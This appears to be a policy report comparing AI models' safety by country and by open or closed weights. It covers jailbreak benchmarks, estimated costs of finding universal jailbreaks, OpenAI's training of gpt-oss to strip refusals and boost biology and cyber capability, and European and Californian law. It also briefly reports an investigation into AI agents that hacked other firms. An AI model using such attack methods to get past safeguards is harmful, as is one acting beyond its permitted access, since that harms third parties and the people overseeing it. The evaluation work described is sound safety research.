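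One of the three jailbreaks had been public since DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 model, and it worked on V4 Pro without any change. This is hard to blame on open weights, because DeepSeek could have blocked a known jailbreak on its own servers. It evidently hadn't, at least by May. (DeepSeek released a safer version in August.)

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is another partial exception. It came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so the evaluators probably used a version hosted by Moonshot, although they may have had special access without the usual filters. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

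The lack of refusals mattered because K3 could do some of this work. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and K3 was well behind the best American models. But the assessment doesn't show that American models would have refused more often, because the evaluators switched off the American companies' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do.

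DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, which may explain weak protection on their hosted services, since users can get the same models elsewhere. This explanation doesn't apply to ByteDance's flagship, Doubao, whose weights are not published.

### Doubao, a closed Chinese model

The Fudan-led study tested Doubao 1.8 alongside three closed American models and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which has open weights. The table shows the percentage of safe results. The ordinary text tests are five sets of questions, mostly direct harmful requests. The tests in the last column use images as well as text.

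| Model | Country | Weights | Ordinary text tests | Text jailbreaks | Image and text jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | Closed | 92 | 54 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | Closed | 88 | 41 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | United States | Closed | 67 | 46 | 68 |
| Doubao 1.8 | China | Closed | 82 | 31 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL | China | Open | 80 | 33 | 79 |

Doubao and Qwen3-VL are both Chinese, so Doubao's score minus Qwen3-VL's is an estimate of $r$ in the earlier equation. The American average minus Doubao's score is an estimate of $n$, since all four of those models are closed.

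On the ordinary text tests, the American average is 82, the same as Doubao's score, so $n$ is about zero and $r$ is about 2 points. Much of this tie is due to Grok's low score, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored higher than Doubao.

The results differ under text jailbreaks, which give the clearest support for nationality of any of these tests. The American average is 47, which gives $n \approx 16$ and $r \approx -2$. All three American models beat both Chinese ones, including Doubao, even though its weights are closed.

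The national pattern does not hold for images. Qwen3-VL scored 79, almost equal to the American average of 80 and higher than both Gemini and Grok. The same subtraction gives $n \approx 22$ and $r \approx -20$. Alibaba probably worked harder than ByteDance to defend against this kind of attack, which is a more likely explanation than that keeping a model's weights secret makes it 20 points less safe. The study includes only one closed Chinese model, so the subtraction counts anything particular to ByteDance as an effect of country or release strategy.

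The ordinary tests also understate how well the Chinese models refuse, because one of the five sets is a multiple-choice test of social bias, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. Qwen3-VL scored 45% on it and Gemini scored 99%. On the other four sets, GPT-5.2 averages 90%, Qwen3-VL 89%, Gemini and Doubao 85% each, and Grok 66%. Both Chinese models, Qwen3-VL (open) and Doubao (closed), do about as well as Gemini or better.

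Small differences in the jailbreak results deserve little weight, because Ma and colleagues have published conflicting worst-case scores. GPT-5.2 scores 82% on their project page but 6% in their paper. Doubao scores 12% on the page and zero in the paper, while Grok scores 4% in both. The paper is the better source because it describes the scoring method, but whether Doubao scores above or below Grok depends on which version is right.

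### Llama 4, an American open-weight model

The Fudan-led study tested no American open-weight model. Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark included one, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, in results that the Future of Life Institute (2025) retrieved in November 2025. The benchmark combines five tests and gives scores from 0 to 1. Most models got nearly full marks on four of the tests, so the useful differences are on the fifth, HarmBench, which is a set of harmful requests.

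| Model | Country | Weights | HarmBench | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | Closed | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | Closed | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | Open | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | Closed | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Open | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | United States | Closed | 0.40 | 0.84 |

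Llama and R1 both have open weights but come from different countries, so their difference of 0.19 on HarmBench is an estimate of $n$, the effect of nationality. The four American closed models average about 0.74, which is 0.08 above Llama, so $r$, the effect of release strategy, looks less than half as large. This seems to favour nationality, but the lead depends on including xAI's Grok. Without Grok, the closed average is 0.85 and $r$ is also 0.19.

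Llama also scored almost exactly the same as Gemini, although Meta released Llama's weights and Google did not release Gemini's. This would be surprising if release strategy strongly affected refusals, and less surprising if each company decides for itself how much effort to put into refusal training. R1 is only one model from one Chinese company, so its low score could just as easily reflect DeepSeek's priorities as China's laws or norms.

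A more recent comparison ranks open-weight models last. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reported in December on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision. The ranking is a reason for concern about open-weight models, but most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the ranking alone can't separate the effect of openness from that of nationality.

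### The spread within each group

Comparing models from the same country with the same release strategy shows how much those two factors leave unexplained. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI compared four closed American models. Its software generated several hundred thousand prompts from known types of attack and looked for universal jailbreaks, which FAR.AI defines as reusable attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. FAR.AI then estimated how much it would cost an attacker to find one.

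| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58, or $24 for cyber alone |

Breaking the most expensive models cost at least 240 times as much as breaking the cheapest. All four models are American and closed, so neither release strategy nor nationality can explain any of that difference.

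Lack of know-how doesn't explain it either. FAR.AI found that every weakness involved a known type of attack, with an existing defence that other developers were already using. Gemini's result is more surprising than xAI's, because Google DeepMind came third in the Future of Life Institute's summer index and xAI came seventh. A company with a good framework and good evaluations can still release a model that someone can break for a few hundred dollars.

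These costs apply to an attacker using FAR.AI's software, and skilled people could probably find more. They also can't be compared directly with the DeepSeek results, which came from a different test. But the public jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek's API took about 15 minutes, and FAR.AI estimates that someone could find the components of some of the successful attacks in about the same time with an ordinary web search. In practice, Grok doesn't seem to have been much better protected by its closed weights than V4 Pro was without them.

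The Chinese open-weight models vary about as much. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reports tests that Holistic AI, a San Francisco company, ran in November 2025 with about 300 prompts per model. The first score is the percentage of safe responses, and the second is the percentage of jailbreaks resisted.

| Model | Country | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | United States | Over 99 | 100 |
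| MiniMax M2 | China | Over 99 | 100 |
| GPT-4.5 | United States | Over 99 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | China | 94 | 87 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | China | 94 | 84 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 81 | 42 |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | China | 87 | 32 |

The five Chinese models resist 69% of jailbreaks on average, compared with 98.5% for the two American models, a gap of about 30 points. But the Chinese models' scores span 68 points. MiniMax M2 matched Claude and beat GPT-4.5, so a Chinese developer can release a model with open weights and still do well on this test. Alibaba's two Qwen models are 52 points apart, which suggests that even grouping models by company is too broad, and that a model's date or purpose also matters.

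MiniMax M2's perfect score on Holistic AI's prompts doesn't mean it would withstand FAR.AI's much larger search. In July 2026, the security company F5 separately tested models' resistance to common attacks and gave M2 about 80 out of 100, behind Claude Sonnet 5's 93. That is still a good score for a Chinese open-weight model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 got 81, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 got 74, and GLM-5.2 got 47.

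### Language and evaluators

GLM-5.2's score of 47 seems inconsistent with CAISI's finding that it might be more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI compared it with only a few of them, on a narrower set of requests. A model's rank can evidently change a lot with the choice of attacks, so one evaluator's ranking of Chinese models isn't a safe basis for conclusions about China.

The language of a test can matter even more. Under one attack in the Fudan-led study, Grok 4.1 Fast was safe 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. On the study's one Chinese-language set of ordinary questions, Doubao tied with GPT-5.2 at 79% and Qwen3-VL got 77%, ahead of Gemini at 74% and Grok at 65%. Developers probably test most in the languages their customers use, so an English test is likely to overstate $n$ and a Chinese one to understate it.

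Ma and colleagues also used Alibaba's models as tools, which could have biased Qwen3-VL's results in either direction. For three of the five ordinary sets, including the one on social bias, they removed questions as too easy if an open-source Qwen model handled them well, so the remaining questions may have been unusually hard for other Qwen models. But Alibaba's Qwen3Guard judged most of the answers, and it may have favored Qwen3-VL if Alibaba trained both models with similar ideas of what is safe.

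Several evaluators have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, CAISI is part of a government that sees China as a rival, and Holistic AI sells tools for making open models safer to use. Its favourable result for MiniMax M2 could help persuade companies to adopt open models, and its poor results for Kimi and Qwen could help sell its tools.

The Fudan-led study of text jailbreaks found the two Chinese models weakest. National loyalty is unlikely to explain that result, since Fudan is a Chinese university, and this makes a national difference under attack more believable. However, the difference was about 16 points in a study with only two Chinese models, and MiniMax M2 shows that it isn't inevitable.

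## What does one company do differently when it opens a model?

The Fudan-led study included only one closed Chinese developer, ByteDance, so it could not separate the effect of China from the effect of that company. Comparing an open and a closed model from the same company avoids this problem because country, staff and culture stay largely the same.

In the earlier notation, $n$ drops out of such a comparison. The difference between a company's closed model and its open one is

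$$\text{gap} = r + m$$

where $m$ is the effect of whatever else differs between the two models, mainly their capability, date and purpose.

Capability, release date and purpose can all matter a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives Meta's small open model 35 points on a general capability index and the closed Muse Spark 1.2 57 points. If Meta tested Glimmer less thoroughly, that might be because it is open or because it is less capable. Release dates matter because laws and industry habits changed between 2025 and 2026. Purpose matters because Meta designed Glimmer for people who want to keep their data on their own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and those people would not want Meta to monitor their requests.

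OpenAI's gpt-oss models probably give the cleanest comparison, because they are similar to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model from the same year. OpenAI put them through much the same final training, and the larger of the two came close to o4-mini on most tests of ability.

### OpenAI postpones gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July 2025. Days before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, as writing that it "can't be deprecated", or retired later. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, about three weeks late.

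Companies postpone closed models too, so a delay alone would be weak evidence that release strategy affects safety practice. But Altman and Clark both gave a reason for the delay that applies only when a company publishes the weights.

### Attacking its own model

Refusal tests are a poor measure of what people could do with downloaded weights, because an attacker can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier open releases, including Gemma and Llama 3, because their developers estimated harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests.

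The team, all at OpenAI, therefore took the attacker's part. They imagined someone with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model in two ways:

1. To stop it refusing, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants, in this case complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities.
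2. To make it as dangerous as possible, they trained one version for biology and another for cyberattacks. The biology version practised with a web browser and on specialist data, including laboratory procedures into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors. The cyber version practised on 264 hacking puzzles.

One of the biology tests shows the problem with refusal rates. It asks long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the hostile training it beat the experts. It did worse at practical problems, and neither it nor any other model in the comparison matched the median expert at finding errors in published laboratory procedures.

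Testing directly whether gpt-oss could help a novice enough to count as High in biology would require trials with real novices, so the team compared it with o3 instead. OpenAI had already judged that o3, a closed model, was below High. If the hostile training couldn't make gpt-oss clearly more capable than o3, gpt-oss was presumably below High too.

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the others. In the cyber tests, every version of gpt-oss scored no higher than o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area.

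This estimate could be too low. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was small and patchy and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also didn't try adding back the dangerous texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Their hypothetical attacker used 2025 methods, but the weights will remain available as methods improve.

One safeguard that OpenAI added for gpt-oss seems to have achieved little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets, which it had not done for o4-mini, but the two models did about equally well in biology once both had stopped refusing. O'Brien and colleagues got much better results by removing almost all risky documents, so OpenAI probably removed too little.

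### A baseline that moved during the tests

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would give attackers anything they didn't already have. Wallace and colleagues write that this question mattered more than in OpenAI's earlier releases because the company could not meaningfully remedy problems after publishing the model. Opening the model therefore changed OpenAI's criterion for release as well as its tests.

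When OpenAI's team began its work, the main rival to gpt-oss was DeepSeek's R1. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1. While the team was still working, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, both of which were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do.

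Two Chinese companies had raised the baseline during those weeks, but gpt-oss was no less capable of helping an attacker than before. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which DeepSeek's relative levels share.

Another imbalance in the comparison erred on the side of caution instead. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm and gave it a browser, but tested the Chinese models without hostile training and mostly without browsing. An attacker could get more out of the Chinese models than OpenAI did, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

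### The reviewers and the modified copies

Before publishing, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to check its method. They read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, had an hour to question the team, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. One of the urgent recommendations it turned down was to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best one, which might have raised its scores.

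The reviewers improved the tests. At their suggestion, OpenAI added a new set of laboratory problems that weren't available online. But the reviewers could advise only on the method, and Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made the decision under its own framework with no external oversight.

Wallace and colleagues had assumed that attackers would remove gpt-oss's refusals, so the hundreds of copies without them don't show that the tests failed. Their estimate of the worst-case danger would be wrong if someone produced a version more dangerous than the one OpenAI had built itself. OpenAI could do little about it by then, so the accuracy of the estimate matters much more for an open model than for a closed one.

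### OpenAI's closed models of the time

Much of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss followed its ordinary practice. The company reused the filters for dangerous text built for GPT-4o, and it used the same techniques as for its closed models to teach gpt-oss to refuse. The table averages OpenAI's results across the categories of each test.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b (open) | o4-mini (closed) |
|---|---|---|
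| Safe answers in difficult conversations | 88% | 83% |
| Safe answers under known jailbreaks | 99% | 98% |
| Keeping to the operator's instructions against the user's | 90% | 95% |

On the first two tests, $r$ is close to zero or slightly in favour of the open model. gpt-oss was weaker on the third, and OpenAI didn't know why. This weakness matters more for an open model, since a business that runs its own copy may have little besides written instructions to keep users in line. (The business can also fine-tune the model to follow them better, which a customer of a closed model often can't.)

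Even the hostile fine-tuning was partly an existing practice at OpenAI. The company had already made non-refusing versions of closed models, including ChatGPT agent, a hosted model that can use a browser and other tools. It had also run benchmarks on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini.

The bigger difference is how OpenAI uses the test results. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and released it anyway, relying on safeguards that run on its own servers. With gpt-oss, OpenAI set out to show that even a version modified by an attacker would stay below the High threshold.

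That difference has grown as models have become more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the closed Astra model Critical for cyberattacks, the level above High, so Astra would fail the gpt-oss test even without fine-tuning. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for the release.

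### OpenAI's later open models

OpenAI followed gpt-oss with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that judge text against a policy the user writes. It fine-tuned them from gpt-oss without additional biology or cybersecurity data and decided that its earlier worst-case estimate still applied, which was reasonable given how similar they are to the original models. OpenAI also tested how they behave as chatbots, a use it doesn't intend, because anyone with the weights can use them that way.

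Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts worried that classifiers whose weights anyone can download would give businesses a false sense of security. An attacker can presumably practise against a private copy until an input gets past it, then use that input on the real service.

In April 2026, OpenAI still described gpt-oss-120b as its most advanced open model. Its main releases that autumn, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, were hosted. OpenAI therefore seems to have run the full worst-case test for only one release, and nobody can yet tell whether it would repeat it under more commercial pressure.

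### Meta opens, closes and opens again

Meta moved from open to closed models, then partly reversed the change. Its flagship models were open when it published its first safety framework in February 2025. Two months later, it released Llama 4 without a public assessment. This broke no promise because, as Özcan and colleagues note, the framework did not commit Meta to disclosing anything.

Meta reported much more safety work for the closed Muse Spark. PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report detailing risk assessments* describes an assessment under a new version of the policy, now called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta found elevated chemical and biological risks, added safeguards and checked that they worked before the release. It also reported how well the model resisted jailbreaks and whether the model could tell when it was being tested.

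Meta largely kept its new habits when it started publishing weights again in August 2026. This weakens the case that withholding weights led to the improvement, which a comparison of these two models alone would support.

| Model | Date | Weights | Safety assessment that Meta published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open | None under its framework |
| Muse Spark | By June 2026 | Closed | Report on severe risks, jailbreaks and awareness of tests |
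| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Summary of evaluations that included catastrophic risk |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | Evaluation under the company-wide framework |

Nvidia, which also offers Glimmer, lists the subjects of the model's safety evaluations as harmful content, risks from acting as an agent, appropriate handling of information, and catastrophic risk. If closing its models had caused Meta's safety practice to improve, one would expect that practice to worsen when Meta released an open model again. Glimmer has less public safety documentation than Muse Spark, but it is also far less capable, so the difference in documentation could easily be part of $m$.

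Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta was already planning to open that model when it released Glimmer, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. The first Muse Spark needed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and any that ran on Meta's servers would not protect a downloaded copy of its successor. Meta gave the open model additional safety training, but none of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood every attack. For the release to be safe, Meta needs either a better defence than those or a good argument that the model adds little to what attackers can already download.

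### Why did Meta rise in the AI Safety Index?

Meta rose from sixth place in the winter 2025 edition of the index to fourth in summer 2026, and its flagship model went from open to closed between the two editions. Much of the rise happened because the two companies it overtook got lower grades than before. Meta's own grade rose by one step, from D to D+.

The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with describing risks and threats in more detail in its framework, and mentions that Meta pays outsiders to report flaws related to catastrophic risks. A company can do both with open weights. Closing a model's weights helps most directly with the indicator on fine-tuning that removes safeguards. That indicator belongs to the current-harms domain, where Meta still got a D-.

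New law explains Meta's better framework more convincingly than the closing of its flagship does. The institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The other four companies' flagships were already closed, so closing can't explain their updates, and there is little reason to think it explains Meta's. But xAI faced deadlines too and fell from fourth place to seventh, so the law evidently doesn't produce a better grade by itself.

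New management may explain some of the remaining difference. In mid-2025, Meta put its AI work into a new division under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. The people who built Muse may have taken testing more seriously than those who released Llama 4, but outsiders have no good way to check this. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Meta's board was adopting a structure that would let it define safety criteria, but that was too late to affect the index, which used evidence only up to 3 June.

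With the new framework, Meta discloses more about its tests but promises less about what it will do if the results are bad. The institute lists Meta among four American companies that weakened or dropped pledges to pause when a model approached a red line, and it still wants Meta to adopt measurable thresholds and audits.

### Google's Gemma and Gemini

Google has offered open Gemma models alongside closed Gemini models since 2024, so no change of strategy complicates the comparison. Google's safety work on Gemini is more extensive. It published evaluations of biological and cyberattack risk for the flagship Gemini model that the Future of Life Institute assessed, whereas Wallace and colleagues cite the first Gemma report as an example of relying on the model to refuse harmful requests.

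Google did more testing on a later open model, Gemma 3 (March 2025). It tested whether the model could help someone make harmful substances, because the model had become better at science, and reported a low level of risk. This suggests that Gemma gets less testing than Gemini largely because it is weaker, in which case the difference is mostly $m$ rather than $r$.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Google's updated framework covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) and the use of models inside the company. Such a framework will usually require more precautions for Gemini than for less capable models, whether or not Google releases the weights, because the dangers it addresses grow with capability.

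Watermarking depends more clearly on how a model is released. The institute praises Google's watermarking, which Google can apply to text from its hosted models by slightly changing how the system chooses among possible next words. Someone who runs Gemma controls that step and can skip the watermark.

### Alibaba's open and closed models

Alibaba offers the same kind of comparison inside China, and its closed flagships don't seem to have better safety documentation than its open Qwen models.

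Özcan and colleagues note that Alibaba released an open-weight model of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Closing its flagship, Qwen 3.5 Max, seems not to have changed this. The safety index's reviewers had no such evaluations for that model either, and Alibaba had published no safety framework for open or closed models.

The institute found Alibaba more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Alibaba falls short specifically on dangerous-capability evaluations and on commitments about what to do with the results.

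Opening a model changes how it is protected during use. According to the institute, Alibaba has two layers of safety work, one by the Qwen team on the model itself and one by the company's security team. A person who downloads an open Qwen model gets the Qwen team's work, but not any protection the security team provides on Alibaba's servers.

Qwen4-Max was released in November 2026, too recently to be in the index. Alibaba says the model rivals the best American ones, so it is a better test than its predecessors. If Alibaba publishes serious evaluations for Qwen4-Max and still publishes none for its open models, release strategy (or capability) will look more important than it does now.

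The Alibaba comparison counts against release strategy as an explanation for missing evaluations, but it doesn't show that nationality is the cause. The omissions could be specific to Alibaba. DeepSeek commissioned and published an outside assessment of V4 Pro in 2026, so a Chinese developer can do more than Alibaba did.

### Which practices moved with the weights

The four companies suggest the following division. The judgments are rough, particularly for Google and Alibaba, whose open and closed models differ a lot in capability.

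| Practice | Does it change when the same company opens a model? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Little | gpt-oss and o4-mini refuse about equally well |
| Filtering of training data | Somewhat | OpenAI halved some biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini |
| Response to a model above a risk threshold | Yes | OpenAI released ChatGPT agent at High, but required gpt-oss to stay below it |
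| Filters, monitoring and watermarks | Yes | They depend on control of the service |
| Having a safety framework | No | Meta kept one through both changes of strategy, and Alibaba had none for either kind of model |
| Publishing dangerous-capability evaluations | Mostly no | Meta did so for open and closed models in 2026, and Alibaba for neither |

Comparisons within a company may still understate the effect of release strategy, because the company's main business stays the same. OpenAI built its thresholds, testing teams and advisory group while it was selling access to closed models, then applied them to gpt-oss. A company that had only ever published weights might never have built them. Conversely, Alibaba made its name with open models and may have carried the same habits over to a closed flagship. Meta partly contradicts this idea because it wrote its first framework while its flagship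 was open, but it published far more under that framework after it had a closed flagship.

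## What does each country's law ask of open and closed developers?

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba have each released both open and closed models while staying in one country, so comparing a company's own models can't reveal much about the effect of law. The laws themselves are better evidence. Very different duties for American, European and Chinese companies would support nationality as the explanation, while duties that depend mainly on whether a company publishes weights would support release strategy, even though a government wrote the rule.

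Some laws apply to companies based in a country, while others apply to companies that sell there. The EU's AI Act covers both Mistral and OpenAI because they offer models in Europe, so it can't explain a difference in safety practice between two companies that both sell there.

### Europe's exemption for open models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. A provider must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, is exempt from the first two duties. Such a provider also doesn't need to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

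Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as "free and open-source" if it makes some businesses obtain a separate commercial agreement. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3, but probably only DeepSeek's licence, which is permissive, would qualify.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The provider then has to test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ computing operations in training. A common estimate of training computation is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, this gives

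$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

or about a third of the threshold. V3 was the basis for R1, one of the strongest open models of its time, so an efficient developer could compete near the frontier and still keep the exemption. (The Commission can designate a model below the line if it judges the model to be equally risky. Newer Chinese models have used more computing, and some have probably crossed it.)

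Above the threshold, open and closed developers have the same formal duties, but these are harder for an open developer to meet. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, calls for safeguards that are robust against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the company releases the model. Since Hossain and colleagues broke every tamper-resistant model they tested, a developer with a dangerous model could meet this standard only by removing the dangerous ability or withholding the weights.

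The Code relaxes one duty because other companies publish weights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, requires strong protection against theft only for models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. This exemption rests on the same marginal-risk argument as DeepSeek's L1 and has the same weakness.

The Act also does little about people who modify open models. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally becomes a provider only after using more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a provider's duties don't apply to most of the thousands of modified copies on Hugging Face.

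### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act and must show compliance some other way.

The table sorts the fourteen developers from the start of this report by country and by whether their flagship model is open or closed. xAI counts as a signer because it accepted the relevant chapter, and Baidu counts as open.

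| | Closed flagship | Open flagship |
|---|---|---|
| American | 4 of 5 (all but Meta) | 1 of 2 (IBM, but not Nvidia) |
| Chinese | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| French | None in this group | 1 of 1 (Mistral) |

A developer's country predicts whether it signed much better than its release strategy does. ByteDance and Alibaba did not sign, although both keep their flagship models closed, while IBM and Mistral signed and publish theirs. The sample is small, and a signature proves only that a company agreed to a method of compliance. Chinese developers may also have less business in Europe to protect.

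### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish breaches of these duties until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, its AI Office can now request information, demand access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, though it still prefers to begin with technical discussions. The powers apply regardless of where a provider has its headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out.

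The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million figure is higher for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a startup with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €3 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than thirty recipients got them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a blog post by the Spanish web consultancy TIC's en la Web. One set of requests covered the safety of the most advanced models, and the other covered copyright and transparency, especially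 at companies that had skipped the earlier voluntary talks or hadn't published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders can't count how many of them publish weights.

The cases that have become public involve closed American developers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both had signed the Code, so signing doesn't spare a company from scrutiny. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

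The EU's strongest power, recalling a model, works much less well on open weights. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases. OpenAI could obey such an order the same day by switching off a hosted model in Europe, but Moonshot couldn't recall the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded.

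The AI Office also has limited capacity to check what providers tell it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Uuk describes an open letter whose signers warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and about computing use, which determines who crosses the $10^{25}$ threshold.

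### Mistral under the strictest law

Mistral's record suggests that strict home-country law does not reliably produce good safety practice. The company is based in the EU and signed the whole Code, yet it came last in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. The index's reviewers had seen no dangerous-capability evaluations for Mistral's flagship model, and METR's list of safety frameworks doesn't include one from Mistral. The company has since released Shieldstral and had outsiders test Large 4.

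The law's timing and scope make this less surprising. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the Commission could fine anyone, and Large 4 appeared four months after that. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so a Mistral model below the threshold would not need the full assessment.

Probably more important, companies that follow the Code report mainly to the AI Office. Under METR's example framework, a company would publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "as necessary". Mistral could therefore send the AI Office a thorough risk assessment and still get an F from reviewers who rely on public documents and a survey it didn't answer. It could also have done little, and neither the reviewers nor a customer deciding whether to trust the model could tell which from public evidence.

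Mistral's low rank is therefore fair evidence about how much the company discloses but weak evidence about what it does in private. The rank also counts against the claim that a developer in a strictly regulated country will look safer from outside. Anthropic and OpenAI must follow the same European rules when they sell in Europe, and both publish far more than Mistral.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of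 any outside evaluators. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which gives some legal force to commitments that used to be voluntary.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Making a model available for other people to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so publishing weights requires the same report as launching an API. A framework has to explain how the company secures its unreleased weights, but the company doesn't have to secure weights it has already published.

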